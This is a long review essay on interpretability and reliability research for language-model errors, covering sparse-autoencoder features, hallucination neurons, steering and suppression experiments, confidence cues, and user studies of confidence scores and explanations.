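In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction in a model's internal states that detects errors can also correct them. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven language models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states detected errors with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. For each model, the researchers then took the difference between the average internal states for wrong and right answers. They added this difference to the state at one layer, just before the answer began, at six strengths (three positive and three negative). None of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned any wrong answer into a right one.

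Roy and colleagues offer two explanations that they can't tell apart. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a fixed change at one layer and one position may be the wrong way to use it. The model may also lack the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that this kind of steering corrected many errors when the model had that knowledge and far fewer when it didn't. A feature that makes a model guess would cause errors, but removing it might only produce "I don't know", which wouldn't count as a correction.

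The absence of corrections is also a little suspicious. Even the best of the seven models, Qwen2.5-7B, got about 180 questions wrong, and a change that altered many of those answers would probably have made a few right by luck. The change may have been too weak to alter many answers, or strong enough to garble them. The share of answers that changed at all would help show which happened.

### Features for uncertainty, for error, and for both

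Single activations are hard to interpret because each one tends to take part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an internal state x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = r(W_enc(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The function r sets most entries of z to zero, and training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and c to keep x̂ close to x and z sparse. Ideally, each entry then represents one recognisable concept. Researchers call these entries features too, and a reliability classifier can take them as input. An experimenter can also set one to zero inside the language model and let the model continue its computation.

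Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used published sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They split 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into one half for finding features and one for testing them. For each question they recorded whether the model was right and the entropy of its probabilities for the four options. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and they set the middle half aside. They then looked for features that were significantly more active in one group than in another:

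| Category | Where the feature is more active | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Uncertain right answers than confident right ones | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | Confident wrong answers than confident right ones | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | Both comparisons | 102 | 934 |

Patel and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to zero at the last token of the prompt and changing the internal state by the resulting difference, leaving everything else in place. Some pure uncertainty features were essential to accuracy, and suppressing a single one lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Suppressing pure incorrectness features had almost no effect. Of the 137 tested in Llama, 68% left accuracy nearly unchanged when suppressed, and the average change was −0.03 points.

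They first screened the mixed features and kept those that lowered entropy without lowering accuracy when suppressed. Suppressing the 55 that passed in Llama cut average entropy by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205, and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%. In Gemma, suppressing 39 features cut entropy by about half and raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Suppressing the same number of random features changed almost nothing in either model.

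Patel and colleagues call the mixed features detrimental to the model's output, but that description fits only the features that passed the screen. When they selected features for lower entropy alone, suppression reduced entropy almost as much, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points. Even when suppression succeeded, it mainly made Llama more certain of the answers it was already giving. A 95%/5% split between two options has an entropy of about 0.2, so Llama was probably giving its chosen options about 95% probability while getting 37% of the questions wrong. If so, its calibration must have become much worse, but the paper doesn't report calibration.

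The mixed features were also the best predictors. A logistic regression on three of them, from layer 18 of 32, reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for the entropy of Llama's final output. Accuracy rose to 81% when Llama answered only the 53% of questions for which this classifier gave at least a 0.6 probability of a correct answer.

A reliability classifier can therefore depend on a feature that plays little or no part in producing the error. The pure incorrectness features are weak candidates for this, since classifiers trained on them ranked answers little better than chance. The mixed features are a more realistic case. They predict correctness well, yet suppressing 55 of them produced a net reduction of only about 3% in Llama's errors. A classifier built on such features could be accurate, and its SHAP values could be faithful to the classifier, even if the features caused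 hardly any of the language model's mistakes.

It is less certain that the pure incorrectness features form a separate, inert group. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of dropping the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others became mixed. The inertness result also comes from suppressing features one at a time, so suppressing several together might still have an effect.

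### Do a few features cause the errors?

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, attribute factual errors in Gemma-2-9B to a small set of sparse-autoencoder features. They first measure how far the features of each answer lie from the average for correct answers. The gap between wrong and right answers grows about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35, so they search for responsible features there. Each feature then gets the score

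C = s × w · (u_wrong − u_right),

where s is the feature's activation, w is the direction it adds to the internal state, and u_wrong and u_right are the vectors that the model uses to score the wrong and the right token. A score of 2 means that the feature's direct contribution to the output adds 2 to the wrong token's lead on the logit scale. The paper reads a positive score as promoting the wrong token and suppressing the right one, but a feature that raises both gets a positive score too if it raises the wrong one more.

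The 100 features with the highest average scores go into a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.93 on questions from HaluEval, which also supplied its training examples, and 0.80 on TriviaQA.

The scores are very concentrated. The top 0.1% of features account for 41% of the total, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0.912. It is 0 when all features have equal shares and approaches 1 when one feature has the whole total. Chen, Fan and colleagues conclude that a small number of features govern hallucination.

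Much of that concentration comes from the autoencoder. Only about 30 of its 131,072 features per layer are active at a time, and inactive features score zero, so the Gini coefficient for a single token would be above 0.999 whether the answer was right or wrong. Averaging over many answers lowers the coefficient, but a sparse autoencoder would probably still produce a high one for almost any behaviour.

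The paper compares its Gini coefficient of 0.912 with a baseline of 0.414 from random permutations. But shuffling the final scores among the features can't change a Gini coefficient, which depends only on the set of values. The baseline may instead come from shuffling each answer's scores separately before averaging. If so, the difference would show that the same features tend to be important across answers, which might be equally true of correct answers.

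The experiments don't justify calling the detection stage "causal", as the paper does. Chen, Fan and colleagues never change a feature inside Gemma and rerun the model. Their main evidence is that the selected features detect errors better than random ones do, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.76, which is evidence only about prediction. The score C does reflect part of the model's computation, because it follows an actual path from the feature to the output. But it leaves out the feature's effects through later layers, which could reinforce or cancel the effect along that path. Computing C also requires knowing the right and wrong tokens in advance, so the method looks for features that favour the known error.

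One of the paper's examples would make a good experiment. When a certain feature in layer 27 is highly active, the model answers "1993" to questions about years, and this answer is wrong in all ten of the top cases. Suppressing the feature would show whether the model still answers "1993" and, if not, whether it gives the right year or another wrong one.

### Why is the signal concentrated in one study and diffuse in another?

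HalluSAE's Gini coefficient describes features' direct contributions to a wrong token, while van Dijk's removals test how well a classifier can predict errors from the remaining attention heads. HalluSAE's concentrated scores therefore need not conflict with van Dijk's finding that many correlated heads carry the signal. A few features could contribute most to the wrong token even if traces of the error are spread across many heads. *HalluTracer* found such overlap between single heads, whose predicted probabilities had an average correlation of at least 0.65 in each of three models.

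Studies of single neurons give better evidence of how the choice of method affects which features look important. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regressions with an ℓ1 penalty on neuron activity in six language models. The regressions kept fewer than 0.1% of the neurons and still detected wrong answers well. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B with three question sets. Detection worked again, but 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the penalty had dropped. When they penalized squared weights instead and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, these included at most a quarter of the original selection. The language model and the questions hadn't changed, so the penalty largely determined which neurons were selected.

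How concentrated an error's causes appear also depends on the language model studied. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) applied one method to five language models that sometimes write a plus for a minus, or the reverse, in otherwise correct mathematics. In four of the models, a few late layers contributed most to the choice of sign. In Phi-4, the contribution was spread across about 15 layers. Because the method was the same, this difference probably comes from the models. HalluSAE and van Dijk differ in method, model and type of feature, so their results can't show whether errors themselves have concentrated causes.

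### Changing the words instead of the activations

An experimenter without access to a model's internals can still change its text. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) did this with three language models' long answers about obscure subjects. Replacing the first error halved the number of later errors, whether or not the replacement was true. The first error therefore helps cause later ones, but apparently not simply because it is false.

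Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, followed an importance analysis with an intervention of this kind. Their main experiments covered seven language models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers measured the probability it gave to its chosen option. They used a linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty to predict this confidence from the frequency of phrases of one to five words. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, "options hmm" and "option wait" were associated with higher confidence, and "really stuck" and "denote" with lower.

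The regression explains the language model's own confidence, and no separate reliability classifier is involved. It also provides little information about correctness. Ozaki and colleagues fitted a second regression to predict whether answers were right and concluded that phrases linked to confidence often have little to do with accuracy. But for this DeepSeek model, the second regression had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance, whether it used phrases of one, two, four or five words. Its zero weights therefore can't show that the phrases are unrelated to accuracy.

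To test for a causal effect, the researchers asked the models to answer again while avoiding the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence (suppression), or while using them (injection). They also tried suppression without telling the model that it tended to be overconfident. These are the expected calibration errors:

| Model | Original prompt | Suppression | Suppression without the warning | Injection |
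|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.323 | 0.312 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.209 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.287 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.196 | 0.132 |

Suppression lowered calibration error in six of the seven models, and the paper presents this as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. It also says that injection made the models more overconfident, as expected, but injection lowered calibration error in five of the seven. Much of suppression's benefit disappeared without the warning, especially for Nemotron, so some of it came from telling the model to be less confident.

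Calibration error is a poor measure of this effect because it depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Under injection, Phi-4 mini's accuracy fell from 66% to 25%. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the model's average confidence under injection was at most 38%. If the model was consistently overconfident before the change, as the paper's plots suggest, its average confidence had been about 94%. In that case, confidence dropped steeply with phrases that were supposed to raise it, perhaps because the instruction disrupted the model's reasoning. Reporting the average confidence before and after each change would test the claim directly.

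Even so, the design is a good model for following up an importance analysis. As a control, Ozaki and colleagues banned random phrases, which made calibration and accuracy worse in all seven models. They took their own phrases from three datasets and tested them on two others. They also lowered those phrases' probabilities during generation, without any instruction in the prompt. This reduced the calibration error in several models and mostly preserved accuracy, which is probably their best evidence for a causal effect. A developer could test a reliability classifier's features in the same way. If the word "wait" has a large negative weight, the developer can make it less likely, generate new answers and count how many are right.

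### How suppression can mislead

A suppression experiment that changes nothing doesn't prove that a feature had no effect, because another part of the model may produce the same result. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a single direction from Llama-3.3-70B's internal state and flipped 13 of 14 incorrect minus signs. The same procedure flipped almost none in Phi-4, although its late layers determined the sign just as clearly. About 15 layers in Phi-4 contributed to the sign, and their combined effect was too strong for this change to reverse. Suppressing related features together can reveal this redundancy, as resetting both features did for the decision tree with two sufficient conditions.

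Even when suppressing a feature corrects errors, the feature may not explain them. In Llama, suppressing a direction corrected wrong minus signs but also turned correct minus signs into wrong ones, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction influences which sign Llama writes, but that doesn't explain why Llama wrote the wrong one. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons linked to wrong answers, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. The neurons seem to affect compliance in general, and factual errors may be only one result.

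Random controls help show how specific an effect is. When Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop wasn't specific to the selected neurons. The selection included every neuron with a non-zero weight, so some may have been linked to correct answers, which could explain why suppressing neurons supposedly linked to hallucination lowered accuracy.

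*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting which previously correct answers an intervention turns wrong. The 1.1-point gain that Patel and colleagues found in Llama is a net gain of about 77 correct answers on roughly 7,000 test questions. It could come from 77 corrected answers and no new errors, or from 577 corrected answers and 500 new errors.

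## What do these explanations tell a user, and do they help?

A user sees an answer, a confidence score and perhaps a few reasons for the score, and must decide whether to use the answer or check it. They usually can't refit the classifier or suppress a neuron. The reasons help if they lead people to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones. No published study appears to have tested this for SHAP-style explanations of a reliability classifier. The closest evidence comes from a classifier with unusually readable features and from user studies of related explanations.

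### Ten named questions

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, wrote ten yes/no questions for each of three datasets. The language model answered each question separately with a number from 0 to 1 and a short reason, which the system logged. A logistic regression combined the ten numbers. In one of the datasets, MNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second. Its questions have names such as semantic_entail, lexical_overlap and quantifier_mismatch.

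The regression predicts s, the probability that the first sentence does not imply the second, whereas a reliability classifier directly predicts whether an answer is correct. The verdict is "not implied" if s is at least 0.5 and "implied" otherwise, and the confidence in the verdict is the larger of s and 1 − s. A negative contribution lowers s, so it raises the confidence when the verdict is "implied" and lowers it when the verdict is "not implied". A user who saw "semantic_entail, −2.44" beside a confidence of 91% could easily misread which way the feature moved the confidence.

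Sun and colleagues give two real examples with GPT-4o-mini and list the weights and values of five of the ten features. Multiplying each weight by its value gives the contributions to the logit:

| Sub-question | Weight | Value in A | Value in B | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| semantic_entail | −2.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −2.44 | −2.44 |
| lexical_overlap | −2.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −1.95 | −1.30 |
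| negation_flip | −2.29 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −2.29 | −2.06 |
| subsequence | −1.21 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.97 | −1.09 |
| quantifier_mismatch | +1.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +1.47 | +1.47 |

The classifier outputs 0.088 for A and 0.13 for B, so it concludes "implied" with 91% confidence for A and 87% for B. GPT-4o-mini's own stated confidence amounted to 0.85 for "not implied" in both cases. The classifier therefore corrected the model's error on A but introduced an error on B.

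The two explanations are nearly the same. The biggest contribution is identical in both, and the largest difference, in lexical overlap, is 0.65. Both are still faithful, because the contributions follow from the formula. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 13% of its verdicts at 87% confidence will be wrong, and an explanation built from the same ten numbers can't show which ones.

A reader can do better than the classifier only by using information it didn't have. Someone who reads the two sentences in B might see that the value of 0.90 for semantic_entail is wrong, but checking that value is almost the same as doing the original task. A narrower question, such as whether one sentence has "all" where the other has "some", would be quicker to check.

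A user who saw only the five listed features would also think A was a much more clear-cut case than it was. The contributions of these features add up to −6.18, which would give an output of 0.002 instead of 0.088. The difference must come from the constant, the five unlisted features and possibly the rescaling step that the method uses for calibration.

Even a readable feature name can mislead. The feature negation_flip has a large negative weight, which favours "implied", although a negation that flips the meaning should suggest that the first sentence does not imply the second. The question may be worded the opposite way to the feature's name, or the weight may compensate for an overlapping feature. A user who sees only the name and the weight can't tell which explanation is right.

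### What readable features cost

Sun and colleagues compared the sub-questions with the model's stated confidence and with a logistic regression on ten paraphrases of the original question, using 25 combinations of language model and dataset. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, rises as the ranking improves and equals 1 when it is perfect. The sub-questions beat stated confidence in 4 of the 25 combinations, and the paraphrases beat it in 9. The two examples above come from one of those 4 combinations.

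The comparison with stated confidence is probably a little unfair to both. GPT-5-nano reported almost the same confidence every time, which can't rank anything, yet it scored between 0.81 and 0.83. According to the paper, guessing should score 0.62 to 0.66. The calculation therefore seems to favour scores with few distinct values, and stated confidence had a median of six distinct levels, compared with 228 for the sub-questions. (Those extra levels are the main benefit that Sun and colleagues found, since they let an operator set a threshold more precisely.)

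This problem matters much less when comparing sub-questions with paraphrases, and the paraphrases ranked better in 20 of the 25 combinations. The difference averaged 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the dataset. In the worst case, GPT-4.1-mini on biomedical questions, the sub-questions scored 0.667, barely better than guessing, while the paraphrases scored 0.960. Both methods need ten calls to the language model per answer, so the main drawback of choosing sub-questions for their readable reasons is a score that is usually somewhat lower and occasionally much lower.

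The reasons also depend on the training sample. When Sun and colleagues refitted the regression on ten resampled splits of the data, only five to seven of the ten weights kept the same sign throughout. Each of the other sub-questions could count in favour of a verdict in one version of the classifier and against it in another. Sun and colleagues present the stable signs as a point in favour of transparency, but a user who is shown all ten reasons also sees the unstable ones.

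They also do not claim that the logged reasons are faithful explanations. The system multiplies 0.90 by a weight, so the contribution of −2.44 correctly describes the regression. The model's sentence about why it chose 0.90 has no comparable link to how it arrived at that number. Users may well pay more attention to the sentence because it is easier to understand.

### A test of reasons for certainty

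The closest user study is *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Its 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a true-or-false verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B and a certainty percentage computed from the model's probabilities for the two verdicts. One group also saw reasons for the certainty, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw no reasons. Everyone could open two evidence documents per claim before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

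The reasons for certainty came from CLUE, a method described in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2026). CLUE finds passages where the claim and the evidence documents agree or conflict, then has the language model describe how these passages affect its certainty. In automatic tests, CLUE's explanations were more faithful to the model's uncertainty than those from ordinary prompting. Warren and colleagues edited some of the explanations by hand to cover the passages and the certainty score.

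| | Reasons for certainty | Reasons for verdict | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was high | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was low | 46% | 50% | 44% |
| Opened all the evidence documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The difference between the first two rows measures how well people separated right verdicts from wrong ones. It was 39 percentage points in the group that saw reasons for certainty and 37 in the other two groups, which is no real difference. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Participants still rated both kinds of reasons as more helpful than what the third group saw, which only restated the verdict and certainty.

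The study's design gave explanations of the model's certainty little chance to help users. Warren and colleagues balanced the eight claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. The certainty score therefore didn't indicate whether a verdict was correct, and users were best off ignoring it. A faithful explanation of the score could help only by exposing a mistake in how the model interpreted the evidence. Testing the same explanations with an informative score would be fairer and closer to how an organisation would use a reliability classifier.

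Access to the evidence probably mattered too. People who saw reasons opened fewer documents but judged the verdicts about equally well, so the reasons may have replaced some of the reading. Warren and colleagues suggest that the evidence compensated for differences between the explanations. If people had had no documents to open, the reasons might have helped or harmed their judgments more.

### Earlier tests of scores and reasons

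An older experiment shows that a confidence score can change when people trust a model without making them more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and could then switch to a model's. Some saw the model's confidence score, worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. They relied on the model more when its confidence was high, while those without the score relied on it about equally at every confidence level.

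The score helped participants judge when to rely on the model, but it didn't make their final predictions more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They did worse than the model even on the cases where it was least confident, so knowing when to distrust it didn't help. A confidence score, with or without reasons, is therefore likely to be more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

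In a second experiment, nine more people saw bars showing each feature's Shapley value instead of a confidence score. They didn't rely on the model more when it was more confident, and their accuracy didn't improve. With only nine people, this is weak evidence that the bars don't help. The bars also explained the income prediction, not the confidence. A reader could in principle work out the confidence by adding up the bars, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that people just checked whether the top features looked sensible. Marital status, for example, would look sensible whether or not the model was confident. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the scores and the bars together, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the bars to a score helps.

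*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested explanations of an uncertainty score, but for an image classifier and with only five medical experts. The experts first saw a picture of a blood cell, the predicted type and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, so the score alone didn't prevent overreliance. The study then added explanations of the uncertainty. These had a mixed effect on the experts' confidence in the most dangerous case, when the classifier was wrong but its uncertainty score was low. Where confidence rose, the experts said this was because the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty.

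van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, tried to make the score itself easy to explain. Their simplest version finds the k most similar past cases and computes

confidence = (cases where this advice was right − cases where it was wrong) / k.

With 15 right and 5 wrong out of 20, the confidence is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The explanation is the two counts. In interviews, operators who supervise ships' automatic positioning systems understood this method better than two standard alternatives and could reproduce its explanations more easily. However, they first chose a more complex method because they expected confidence to be hard to estimate in their work.

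In a follow-up survey, 40 people imagined a self-driving car that advised them to switch on its automatic mode. They preferred a general summary of past experience to the same summary plus a specific case in which the advice had been wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that this could be confirmation bias and warn that the preference isn't a reason to leave such cases out. The two studies measured what people understood and liked, but not whether they relied on the advice at the right times, so we can't tell from them whether the explanations helped.

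### Feeling surer without being more accurate

Explanations of AI systems often raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw an explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their overall accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose. The statistics reported for this second study imply that it had only about 27 participants.

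*Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. People saw a language model's explanations of its answers about images, along with scores for the quality of the explanations. One score measured how well an explanation matched the image. The other, contrastiveness, measured how well it supported the chosen answer over the alternatives. On one dataset, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1% and reduced overreliance by 15.4%, compared with showing the explanation alone. The scores also worked better than random numbers in the same format, so the improvement came from the information in them, not just from seeing a number.

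This suggests that developers should measure users' decisions as well as their ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which puts text from a language model beneath feature-importance charts, measures perceived understanding and perceived trust. Either could rise even if users accepted more wrong answers.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Few users know what "−0.9 in log-odds" means, so one idea is to have a language model turn the importance scores into sentences. The best test of this idea also used language models as the readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees to forecast a household's weekly electricity use and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the SHAP values as up to six bullet points. The same two models then judged the forecasts, with or without the text. Some readers in the first task saw no SHAP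 values. The comparisons below leave them out, so they isolate the effect of adding the prose.

In the first task, readers guessed how large the forecast error was. They were right 41.7% of the time without the text and 39.2% with it. Readers without the text were right 45.0% of the time in a second experiment, so a difference this small means little. The second experiment also gave some readers the text for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for readers of the correct text, and the two groups were about equally confident. Both were slightly more confident than readers who saw no text, although the increase for the mismatched text was of borderline statistical significance.

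The most worrying result came from forecasts based on corrupted data, in which past electricity use was too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones. The readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the text and 15% with it. On normal data, the share of forecasts they correctly called reliable rose from 95% to 98% with the text. The text made them more willing to accept a forecast whether or not it was sound. Lukassen and colleagues say the text faithfully described the SHAP values of the corrupted data, so even a faithful explanation can falsely reassure readers.

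People may not react as these two models did. But reliability classifiers face a similar problem when a question is unlike anything in their training data. A fluent account of the usual features could hide that the score is unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs, preferably before the text.

A language model may also describe what a feature's name suggests instead of what the classifier does. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used four small language models to predict outcomes such as bankruptcy from financial data. They gave each model a feature's name and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. When the models also had to give a reason, their answers agreed with the SHAP values of their own predictions for 29% to 57% of the features, compared with 33% for guessing. Some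 of the disagreement may come from the wording, because the models were asked about the feature's impact on the task, not on their own output.

A model that receives the actual scores should do better than this, but it might still "correct" the negative weight of a feature called negation_flip. AlMarri and colleagues suggest replacing feature names with neutral labels in the prompt and restoring them afterwards. A developer could also check automatically that every sign and ranking in the text matches the scores, without judging how well the text reads.

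Asking a language model to justify the answer itself is riskier still. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked facts that an AI had extracted from three science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Participants received either the whole article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation. The paragraphs saved time, and people judged the facts about as well as with the whole article. The explanations also saved time but made people less likely to notice errors. The prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so the result applies to systems that ask why an answer is reliable without first establishing that it is, but probably not to every kind of explanation.

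### What can a user act on?

An explanation is most useful when it shows the user what to check. "Repeated answers disagreed" does this if the interface also shows the answers. A user who sees four different dates for the same event knows which fact to check. According to a summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), earlier research found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one in five participants suggested that language models should cite sources consistently, and several wanted a confidence score.

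Other features are less useful to users. An attention-head weight, such as those in van Dijk's classifier, may help a developer debug the classifier, but a user can't check it or act on it. The table gives possible wordings for five kinds of feature, with invented numbers.

| Feature | Possible wording | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | "The model answered 20 times and gave four different dates." | Check the date in a source |
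| Record on similar questions | "The model got 9 of the 20 most similar test questions right." | See whether those questions really are similar |
| Question type | "The model gets 40% of questions with numerical answers right." | Check all such answers, since this one may be no worse than the others |
| Answer length | "In testing, long answers were wrong more often." | Check the claims one by one |
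| Attention-head weight | None that would help | Nothing |

These wordings describe what was observed without suggesting why the language model might have been wrong. "The model was unsure of the date" is an interpretation that the feature doesn't establish, though it sounds more natural than "the model gave four different dates". The wording for question type also shows that the evidence is about a group of questions, which matters if the classifier relies on a shortcut.

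Users may also respond to an explanation by trying to raise the score instead of checking the answer. They could ask for a shorter version of the same answer, or repeat the question until the answers agree. An interface could reduce this risk by suggesting a check, such as opening a source, next to each reason.

A fixed template can produce most of these sentences without a language model. Van der Waa and colleagues use one, and their system fills in the confidence and the number of past cases for and against the advice. A template would also suit the classifier of Mbacke and colleagues, which already looks up the language model's record on similar questions. Templates read less smoothly than generated prose, but they can't add a reason that isn't in the data. The sentence should still mention any other features that had a larger effect on the score, because a user would otherwise take the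 record on similar questions to be the whole explanation.
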